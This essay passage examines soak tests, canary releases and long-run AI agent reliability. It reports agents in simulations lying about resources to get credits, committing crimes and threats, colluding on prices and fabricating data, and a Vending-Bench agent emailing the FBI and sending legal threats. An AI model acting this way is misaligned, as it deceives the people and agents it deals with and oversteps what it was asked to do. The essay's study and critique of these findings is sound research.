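
Canary releases are also usually too short to reveal software ageing, the gradual loss of memory or other resources in a program that runs without a break. Engineers look for ageing with soak tests, which run a program under steady load for many hours or days. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) cites early research on a network of Unix workstations, in which Garg and colleagues attributed 33% of recorded failures to ageing. They also found that memory would run out sooner than any other resource they monitored.

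In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) tested four small web services written by a language model. They first checked that each service worked, then ran it under heavy load for 50 hours on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Memory use rose in all four tests. In the test of a service that stored credit card details, it grew by about 1.5 GB, a rate that would fill the machine's memory in about three weeks.

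In a soak test of another of the services, a monitoring tool, response times dipped during the first 20 hours, then rose from about hour 25 until the end. Memory use spiked briefly throughout but began to rise noticeably around hour 30. A 24-hour test would have ended before either rise appeared. As this was one service under artificial load, the exact hours mean little for other programs.

Response times were a poor guide to memory loss. In the credit card test, where memory use grew fastest, response times peaked around hour 25, then returned to normal, and trended downward overall. The 48-hour follow-up by Santos and colleagues also found mixed trends in response time and in the number of requests handled, although memory use rose in nearly every case.

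This is a problem for canary releases because Google advises teams to rely mainly on errors and response times. Higher resource use doesn't necessarily make a program worse for its users, and engineers may start to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The advice makes sense for a 30-minute canary, but memory deserves more weight in a soak test because it may be the only measurement that changes before a crash.

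Short tests also usually miss memory leaks and raise more false alarms, according to *Software Aging Detection Based on Differential Analysis* (2016), because memory use can rise for a while for harmless reasons. Suppose the leaking server's memory use normally varies by 200 MB as traffic changes. Its leak of 20 MB an hour takes 10 hours to add that much, so a shorter test could easily miss it. A leak of 1 MB an hour would take 200 hours, more than eight days, and would crash the server after about 11 months.

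If engineers wait for a crash instead of tracking memory, the test has to last as long as the program will ever run without a restart. Planned restarts can make this practical. If a team restarts its servers every week, a one-week test at the highest expected load covers the memory a server can lose between restarts. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan describe several kinds of planned restart. The Apache web server replaces its worker processes after they have handled a certain number of requests. Some groups of servers restart one machine at a time, either at fixed intervals or when measurements suggest a machine is running short of resources. But a restart does not empty a full disk or reset a drive's count of operating hours.

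Engineers can find some causes of ageing by examining the code, without waiting. In the follow-up study, Santos and colleagues used automatic analysis tools and AI-assisted review. They found missing clean-up steps and stored data that could grow without limit, either of which might explain the rising memory use.

### When fast rollback justifies a short watch

A good argument for short canaries is that if engineers can reverse a bad release quickly, a fault that gets past the canary may do less harm than the extra waiting needed to catch it. Google gives the example of a version that fails on 20% of requests. A 30-minute canary with 5% of the traffic does as much damage as 18 seconds of complete outage. If the same fault appears only after the version has reached everyone, and engineers take 30 minutes to reverse it, the damage equals 6 minutes of complete outage. If one release in 100 hides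 such a fault, the average damage per release equals less than 4 seconds of complete outage.

A week of extra watching would delay the other 99 releases, including repairs and security updates. It would also encourage teams to put more changes into each release. Google favours small, frequent releases, partly because they are easier to reverse.

An outage of Google's Gemini API, the service through which customers' programs use its AI models, fits this argument fairly well. According to Google Cloud (2026), a change to a safety filter's configuration caused trouble on 27 February 2026 when certain requests arrived. Automatic monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They reversed the change and added capacity, and the service had fully recovered within two hours of the first errors. Many requests failed during the outage, but most customers could presumably retry later.

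The argument fails when rolling back doesn't undo the harm. Nobody could recover the data on HPE's failed drives, and earlier versions of the firmware had the same fault, so there was no safe version to return to. Google's calculation of the harm from a canary covers only availability, and Google notes that it leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

Rollback can also be slow when a whole system fails at once. When Google's new quota check failed in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used an existing kill switch to turn off the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Congdon concluded that kill switches are necessary but do not replace trying new code gradually.

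Cloudflare's security systems kept some of its engineers from reaching the tools they needed for the repair, and the outage had disabled other internal systems. Cloudflare has since set up backup access for 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using it.

When a failure appears late, engineers may not know which release to reverse. Suppose a company releases 20 times a day, and one new version writes temporary files that fill a server's disk after 400 hours. By the time the disk is full, the company has made about 333 further releases. Engineers would suspect the most recent ones first, but none of those caused the fault. After they find and reverse the right release, they still have to clear the disks before the servers will work again.

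## Do AI agents fail more often as a run goes on?

Soak tests work for a web service because the program does much the same thing on its second day as on its first. In an AI agent's run, each action builds on the ones before, so the later hours may be harder than the early ones. Suppose developers test an agent on one-hour runs and it succeeds in 90% of them. If the hazard stays constant, the agent will get through an eight-hour run 43% of the time (0.9^8). If the hazard falls, with a *k* of 0.6 in the Weibull formula, it will succeed 69% of the time, and if the hazard rises, with a *k* of 1.5, only 9%. The one-hour results are consistent with all three forecasts, so the developers can't predict the eight-hour success rate from them without knowing how the hazard changes.

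### A half-life for agents

Much of the debate rests on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and compared the results with the time people need for the same tasks. They estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, this was 59 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 15 minutes.

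In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The proposal also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which is within the margin of error. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so this model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

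A constant hazard would make sense if a long task consists of many small ones and the agent has to get all of them right. Agents that noticed and repaired their mistakes would succeed on long tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts, and people seemed to. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, would have been about 0.4% (0.5^8), but it was above 20%.

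### Two curves that fit equally well

In January, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change. The fitted *k* was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. It was significantly below 1 for every model, which would mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. This result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

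But the Weibull curve fits the data no better than the logistic curve that METR uses. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models. The two curves are nearly the same around 50% success but differ at very high and very low success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve but calls horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

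The 50% horizon is far less sensitive to such choices. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 very easy tasks to tell the two curves apart on such tasks. Data are also scarce for long tasks, because the strongest agents now complete most of them. METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

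### Longer tasks are not later hours

Neither Ord nor Hamilton had data on what happens partway through a run. METR's data show whether an agent completed a task, and each task has only one length. The curves therefore compare one-hour tasks with different tasks that take eight hours, not the first hour of a run with its eighth. These hours also measure human labour, not how long the agent runs. METR (2026) lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that a time horizon is how long an AI can work independently.

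A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall as a run goes on, even when it is constant in every task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 5% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard per hour, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
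| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 73% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 44% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33% | 7% |

The apparent hazard drops to a quarter of its starting value, although no agent becomes more reliable during any run, because by eight hours almost all the successes come from easy tasks. The hazard of a new product falls in its first weeks for a similar reason, as the defective units drop out. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote, and Hamilton pointed out that task length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

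Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, the *k* fitted to such a curve is only a lower limit on the *k* within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53. Hamilton's result therefore gives little reason to expect agents to become more reliable as a run goes on.

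Repeated runs of the same task help, because the difficulty is the same each time. An agent that has to complete a task twice faces double the total hazard. Zhao's method looks for the longer task on which a single run succeeds as often as two runs in a row succeed on the shorter one. If the longer task is twice as long, doubling the length doubles the hazard, so *k* is 1. If it is less than twice as long, the hazard is rising. (The ratio of the lengths is 2^(1/*k*).)

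Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the main analysis, the hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in an older set of data and for nine of ten in a newer set. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human completion times had been measured rather than estimated, the counts fell to three of five and none of ten. The evidence for a rising hazard in these data therefore depends largely on the tasks with estimated times.

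The method also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the model multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did chains of 24 and 48 steps that began with the same 24 steps. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second small model, given chains of 48 and 96 steps, did 32 percentage points worse on the shared steps in the longer chain. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A short test can therefore overstate how well an agent will do even in the opening part of a long run.

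Because Zhao scored every step, the experiments also show what happens within a run. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual rate was 50 percentage points lower, so the hazard must have risen during the run for at least some chains. When Zhao gave the model the correct result after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. A restart clears a memory leak in a similar way, but in real work it may be hard to get an intermediate result known to be correct.

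### What a long run adds

An agent can do worse on long tasks simply because there is more to get right. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, proposed a way to measure whether anything else is going on. Testers divide a long task into stages and test the agent on each stage separately, with the earlier stages already complete. Multiplying the success rates gives the expected success on the whole task. They then have the agent do the whole task in one run and calculate:

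horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time in short tests. Its expected success rate on all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that the ordinary accumulation of errors explains the result. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in a full run than the short tests predict, perhaps because it learns from the early stages.

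A positive residual may arise because the agent's earlier edits damaged the code, because a long record of past actions distracted it, or because it lost track of the goal. To find the cause, Peng and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history while leaving the code as it is.

The residual also takes many runs to measure. By their approximate formula, 20 attempts at each repair and 20 full runs would give a margin of error of about ±1.4, as large as the residual itself. With 200 of each, the margin would shrink to about ±0.4.

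### Agents that build on their own work

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) arranged 304 bugs from 54 real Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Seven models attempted each bug under two conditions. Average success per bug was 58.9% when all the earlier bugs in the chain had been fixed correctly, and 36.5% when the model had to work with the code its own earlier attempts had left.

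When GPT-5.5 worked on code it had changed itself, it solved 63% of first bugs, 41% of second bugs and 28% of third bugs. The later bugs were not harder in themselves. When it started from code with correct earlier fixes, it solved 61%, 70% and 76%.

This overstates how steeply the hazard rises, because a hazard counts only runs that have not failed yet, and these agents went on to the next bug whether or not they had fixed the last one. The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. So over three bugs, a first failure became only slightly more likely, but its effects carried over to later bugs. In 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs in the basic set-up, the same model could fix the bug when the earlier fixes were correct. Where Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single file, the agent had usually left an earlier fix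 incomplete. An agent that keeps working for hours after an unnoticed mistake may therefore leave more to repair than one that stops.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger pieces of work, using 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80% when they tackled each goal separately, starting from the project's real code. When they built continuously on their own code, the best score was 38.03%. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate goals and 21.1% when building continuously.

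These scores give partial credit, so they cannot be used as survival rates. They combine the share of required new functions that work with a measure of how much existing software the agent avoided breaking. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the goals in continuous work.

The agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate, but the faults they introduced into older features accumulated. A tester who checked only the new features would have noticed little decline. Deng and colleagues found the faults because they also reran tests of existing behaviour, an average of 6,218 for each goal, compared with about 17 tests of new functions.

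Condensing an agent's history, known as compaction, can make the agent perform worse, as it did for the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Jin and colleagues' agents succeeded on the third bug in a chain 27.7% of the time when they kept their full history, and 20.6% when software summarised the older part. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software projects in which none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without it. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the runs that needed compaction may already have been going badly.

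### Accuracy from step to step

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances. In long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as an accelerating hazard. But the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. Once an agent has recorded the wrong balance, its later answers will often be wrong even if it makes no new mistake. The drop is therefore compatible with a constant hazard, and a constant-hazard curve fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

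In the other eight, success held up until the task reached a certain length and then collapsed. This would be the worst case for anyone extrapolating from short tests. In a task of following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps and 87% of the time at eight. A constant hazard would imply about 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Each rate seems to come from only about 15 runs, though chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

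Mittal's models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old, and some very small open models. The tasks were also much simpler than real work. Current agents can handle far more than 16 steps, so the lengths at which these models collapsed don't predict when newer ones will. Mittal's data also don't show whether newer agents follow the same pattern over longer runs.

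An agent's hazard could plausibly rise during a run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and found that planning errors and memory failures became dominant as tasks required more steps. An agent can forget an instruction only after enough else has happened. But a language model assigned most of these failure labels after the runs had ended, so they describe the failures without proving what caused them.

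*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. Until one can, a constant hazard is a reasonable first guess, but not a cautious one. The evidence that agents become more reliable during a run comes mainly from comparing different tasks. Studies that compared short and long versions of the same task mostly found that agents did worse on the long version than their results on the short one would predict.

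### Failing a task and doing harm

All these studies measure whether agents complete their work correctly. Someone deciding on a release also needs to know whether an agent will do harm. An agent that gives up and reports an error has failed harmlessly, while one that finishes the job and passes every test might have deleted a customer's backups to free up disk space.

The risk of harm can grow as agents get better at their tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour and stops when it fails. After ten hours, its safety instructions drop out of the text it can process, and harm becomes possible. About 35% of runs last that long. If a better model has only a 1% chance of failing in each hour, about 90% of its runs last that long. The late harm could then occur in about 2.6 times as large a share of the better model's runs as in tests of the older one.

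Researchers could estimate the hazard of harmful actions with methods they already use. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) modelled the chance, at each of up to 20 steps, that an agent would claim a reward early instead of waiting. The same approach could treat task failure and harm as two ways for a run to end. However, evaluations seldom record the outcome of each attempt in enough detail for this, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026).

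Apart from a few long simulations, covered in the next section, much of the evidence on harm consists of individual cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Like doctors' reports of side effects, the list leaves out the runs without trouble, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the hazard rises as a run goes on.

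## What have weeks-long agent trials shown?

A simulation, unlike a list of incidents, can record every action, harmful or not. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left five groups of ten AI agents to run a simulated town for 15 days without human direction. Each group had its own copy of the town.

Every agent had an energy level that fell constantly. An agent died when its energy reached zero, which ended its run. Agents could also vote to remove one another. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more at regular grant rounds, where agents presented their achievements and voted on who deserved the money. They could choose from more than 120 actions, such as writing blog posts or proposing laws. Three were crimes: punching another agent, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building. All agents received the same warnings that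 these were illegal.

In four of the towns, one model powered all ten agents. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
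| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 | 4 |

The crime counts for the single-model towns come from a blog post by Emergence AI, the company behind the *Emergence World* study. The post reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the table uses the paper's figure of 237. The paper is also inconsistent about fires, attributing 28 to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another.

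Akkil and colleagues had an AI model flag possible lies in the logs, then checked each flag against the records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town. Some of the other flagged statements were true reports of thefts and fires.

The town with no crimes had the most verified deceptions. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The count of deceptions excludes 11 false statements that agents made as part of declared experiments. A test that counted only punches, thefts and fires would have found no failures in this town.

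Still, the comparison makes Claude look worse than it should. A lie told to five agents counts as five lies, and the Claude town's flags came from only about six episodes. Claude's agents also had far more time to lie than Grok's. If all ten Grok agents had lived for the full four days, their rate would have been 0.1 verified deceptions per agent per day, compared with 0.12 in the Claude town.

### What the second week added

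Akkil and colleagues argue that tests lasting minutes or hours miss behaviour that emerges only over long periods, but much of what they found appeared within a few days. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and five agents had committed offences by the end of the first day. The Claude agents passed twelve laws on their first day and kept passing laws in much the same way.

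The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died within a week because they neglected to renew their energy. This late failure came from a shrinking reserve, so anyone watching the energy levels would probably have predicted it.

According to the paper, the outcomes were "essentially fixed" by the end of the first week. These outcomes are broad labels, such as "stability" and "collapse", that the researchers themselves assigned, and they leave out a lot. For example, the mixed town is labeled "complexity" even though it ended with three agents, which meets the paper's definition of a collapse. A later section covers forecasting from the first week.

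A one-week trial would have missed the deception in the Claude town. The daily totals cover 17 calendar dates, and the town has no flags on the first nine but 29 by the last. If the six or so episodes had been equally likely to fall on any date, the chance of all of them falling in the last eight would be about 1%. This looks like a real late failure, although technical errors caused the flagging model to skip up to 200 of the town's actions, so it could have missed an earlier lie. It is not clear what changed around the tenth day. A shortage of credits is not an obvious cause, since the agents who claimed to have none were lying.

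The first violations by a Claude agent in the mixed town also came on the tenth day. An agent called Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Kade had the same role and model but lived alongside Flora, a Gemini agent that kept setting fire to buildings. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on how the agents around it behave. Grok agents, by contrast, committed violations less often in the mixed town, in 0.4% of their actions compared with 4.6% in their own town.

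The counts for Claude are weak evidence of drift. Its two agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, and Kade's three violations all occurred in one episode. If the ten agents in the Claude town were all as active as Kade was there, they took about 18,000 actions. At one episode per 8,168 actions, they would have had about two episodes, with an 11% chance of none. Kade's threat to Flora is stronger evidence because it listed the fires. Such provocation takes time to build up, so a trial of a few days would have contained less of it.

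Crime in the mixed town levelled off in the second week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had come to a natural end or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. Emergence AI dates the change to about 8 April, the eleventh date of the trial, "when 7 of the agents died". Those deaths seem enough to explain the change.

In the Gemini town, where nobody died, the flagging model marked about 36 actions a day over the first seven dates and 77 a day over the other ten. Part of that rise may come from agents writing about earlier crimes, which the model also flagged. The paper describes the growth in actual crimes as nearly steady. One week was enough to show that this town was violent, and the second week mainly confirmed that it did not calm down.

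### One town per model

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcome was the same every time, but they report only one run of each in detail. Ten agents in one town count as one independent unit, not ten, because a fight between two of them can draw in the others. The study therefore provides a single unit for testing whether Claude agents begin to lie after nine days.

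The models were cheaper versions, chosen because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and the companies' best models might behave differently. The instructions also encouraged misbehavior. They told agents that they could gain influence if they "assert social dominance through physical interactions", gave punching as an example, and then added that violence was criminal. The role description of one agent, the "conflict mediator", began by telling it to manufacture conflict. All five towns used the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between models, but they make the crime counts a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in an office.

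Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is an enterprise AI startup, as Angelo (2026) notes in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The company concludes in its blog post that "formally verified safety architectures", which use mathematical proofs to guarantee that an agent cannot take certain actions, must become a foundation of future autonomous systems. The study did not compare towns with and without such an architecture, so it cannot show that one would have helped. The researchers did release their prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

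### Choices on a shrinking budget

Many agents work with limited resources, such as money, computing time or a customer's patience. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) used a model called a survival bandit to work out how an agent that maximizes total reward should behave as those resources run down. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, gains add to the player's budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero.

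The value of a choice then has two parts:

value = average immediate reward, with losses capped at the current budget + average future reward, counting only outcomes in which the run continues

The first part encourages gambling, because an agent with 10 points can lose at most 10. The second part encourages caution, because an agent can't earn anything more once its run ends.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can reply in three ways, and the last two columns show what happens when 10 points remain:

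| Reply | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the assistant | Chance that the conversation survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 every time | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

Suppose the assistant expects only one more exchange. The moderate answer is best for the user on average. But the assistant counts the loss of 100 points as a loss of 10, so it values the very detailed answer at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points and the moderate one at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. It chooses the very detailed answer, and if the reply goes badly, the user bears the other 90 points of damage. The assistant makes this choice at any budget below 50. Above 50, it has enough to lose that it prefers the moderate answer, as the user would.

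When the assistant expects a long future, the same small budget makes it cautious instead. It asks for more detail, gaining a point each time, until it has more than 20 points and could survive one bad moderate answer. In this example, the threshold between gambling and caution is somewhere between 100 and 200 remaining exchanges. An agent running out of resources may therefore become timid or reckless, depending on how much of the run it thinks is left.

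In economics, the person an agent acts for is called the principal. The principal here can't deter a reckless agent with a bigger penalty, because an assistant with 10 points would lose only 10 whether the penalty for the worst result was 100 points or 1,000. Raising the reward for asking for more detail to above 9 points would change the assistant's choice, because asking never leads to the worst result. If every option carried some risk of that result, the principal might have no way to prevent it by adjusting rewards.

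Agents and principals can also have different time horizons. A company may care about its customers for years, while its agent plans only to the end of the current task. A trial can create the same problem, because an agent that knows when the trial ends has less to lose in the final steps and may take risks that it would avoid in open-ended use. If a trial gives every agent a generous budget and stops before any of them runs low, its results don't show how agents behave when they are almost out of money.

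Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that this theory describes perfectly rational agents with one resource and known odds. Language models may do nothing like this calculation. To test the theory, researchers would have to give the same agent different budgets and amounts of remaining time, then measure the risks it takes.

### A vending machine business

One early trial did vary the budget, though it measured sales instead of risk. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who work at the agent-testing company Andon Labs, asked agents to run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to email suppliers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time and could cover more than 200 simulated days.

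Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini, a small model, five times at each setting of starting money and daily fee. When they cut the starting money from $500 to $100, the model sold far fewer items, partly because the fee used up its money before its business was established. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the results varied too much to be sure. A fee of $5 a day ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee did not raise sales, because the model tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. The experiment shows that a tight budget shortens runs, but it does not show whether an agent takes more risks as its money runs out.

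In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs that failed.

Most of these failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that the goods were there as soon as the day began. It tried to stock the machine and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. The agents drew far-reaching conclusions instead:

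- In a run that lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- o3-mini began to describe its actions in words instead of carrying them out, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

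A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it looked at an old email, found that the goods had arrived and started selling again.

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling after 102 days, o3-mini after 86 and Claude 3.5 Haiku after 8. These times do not prove that the risk of failure rises during a run. Every delivery gives an agent another chance to misread a date, so some failures will appear late even if the risk per delivery stays constant. The greater problem is that agents seldom recovered from misreading a date. A short trial that happened to include this mistake would show most of what a long one does, except for how strange the agent's behaviour can become afterwards.

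Backlund and Petersson concluded that full memory could not fully explain why the agents failed. At each step the model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, along with any notes it chose to look up. They compared the day this memory filled up with the day sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sales stopped 51 days after the memory was full.

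That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, 86 days before its memory filled up. Without it, the correlation for the other eight models rises to 0.81. Even that is weak evidence that full memory causes failures, because a model that does more each day will both fill its memory and run into trouble in fewer simulated days. Better evidence comes from an experiment that gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, which they should not have done if forgetting had been the main problem. Agents can also misread a delivery date before their memory is full.

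Newer models do much better. The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a simulated year and scores each model by its final bank balance. It also adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094.

Those margins suggest that total collapses have become less common. If one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had ended with nothing, the model's margin would have been at least $3,900. But with no collapses in only five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

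A bank balance also does not show how an agent made its money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a year-long simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under false names. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. This conduct had a clear trigger, so testers could look for it without waiting a year.

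Other researchers have built simulations of online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026) compares agents at different scales of operation and tracks how their performance changes over time. This comes closer to separating the effect of a longer run from that of a larger business, which a simulation of a single vending machine can't do. Akkil and colleagues have so far kept their runs at 15 days but plan to vary the length.

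### Deception over fourteen tasks

Some dishonesty may show only when someone compares an agent's statements over a whole project. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions*, gave agents 14 linked tasks for an invented startup, from market research to a launch plan. A second AI model acted as the manager and could return each piece of work up to twice. About half the tasks came with an unexpected event, such as missing data or a demand from the board. After the project, a third model, GPT-5, read the full record and judged each exchange.

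The share of exchanges that GPT-5 judged deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, across 11 models with 20 projects each. Most of these cases were fabrications. For example, Qwen3-235B claimed that 33% of lost customers had left for a particular reason and cited a company file that did not contain that figure.

The definition of deception was broad enough to include presenting outside information as if it came from the company's files, which may often be carelessness. The rates also depend on the judgement of one AI model, GPT-5. When researchers in Emergence World checked an AI model's flags against hard records, fewer than half of those from the mixed and Gemini towns held up. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the rates, since GPT-5 judged every model by the same standard. Three of the models also ranked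 in the same order when they planned a student event instead.

Models whose projects took more exchanges had higher deception rates, with a correlation of 0.72. This does not establish that agents grow more dishonest over time, because every project had the same 14 tasks and became longer only when the manager sent work back. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models needed more attempts and also made things up more often. Qwen3-235B's false figure appeared in the fourth round, so that failure did not require a long project.

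Xu and colleagues found signs that the problem can build up within a project. Some agents began with small lapses, such as citing a file from an earlier task without saying so, and moved on to fabrication when the manager let it pass. Others repeated the same deception after the manager had objected to it. These are individual cases chosen for close reading, so they show that escalation happens but not how often.

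Pressure had a clearer effect. Xu and colleagues gave two models the same events at four levels of urgency. Both models deceived more often as urgency rose from the lowest level to the third. At the highest level, GPT-4o became more honest again, and its replies began to include explicit statements about the need for honesty. A tester who tried only ordinary conditions and the most extreme emergency could therefore miss the level at which GPT-4o deceived most often.

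## How long do AI developers test before release?

The simulated towns ran for 15 days, which is longer than some outside testers get with a new model before its release. In February 2025, METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before release. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model being tested.

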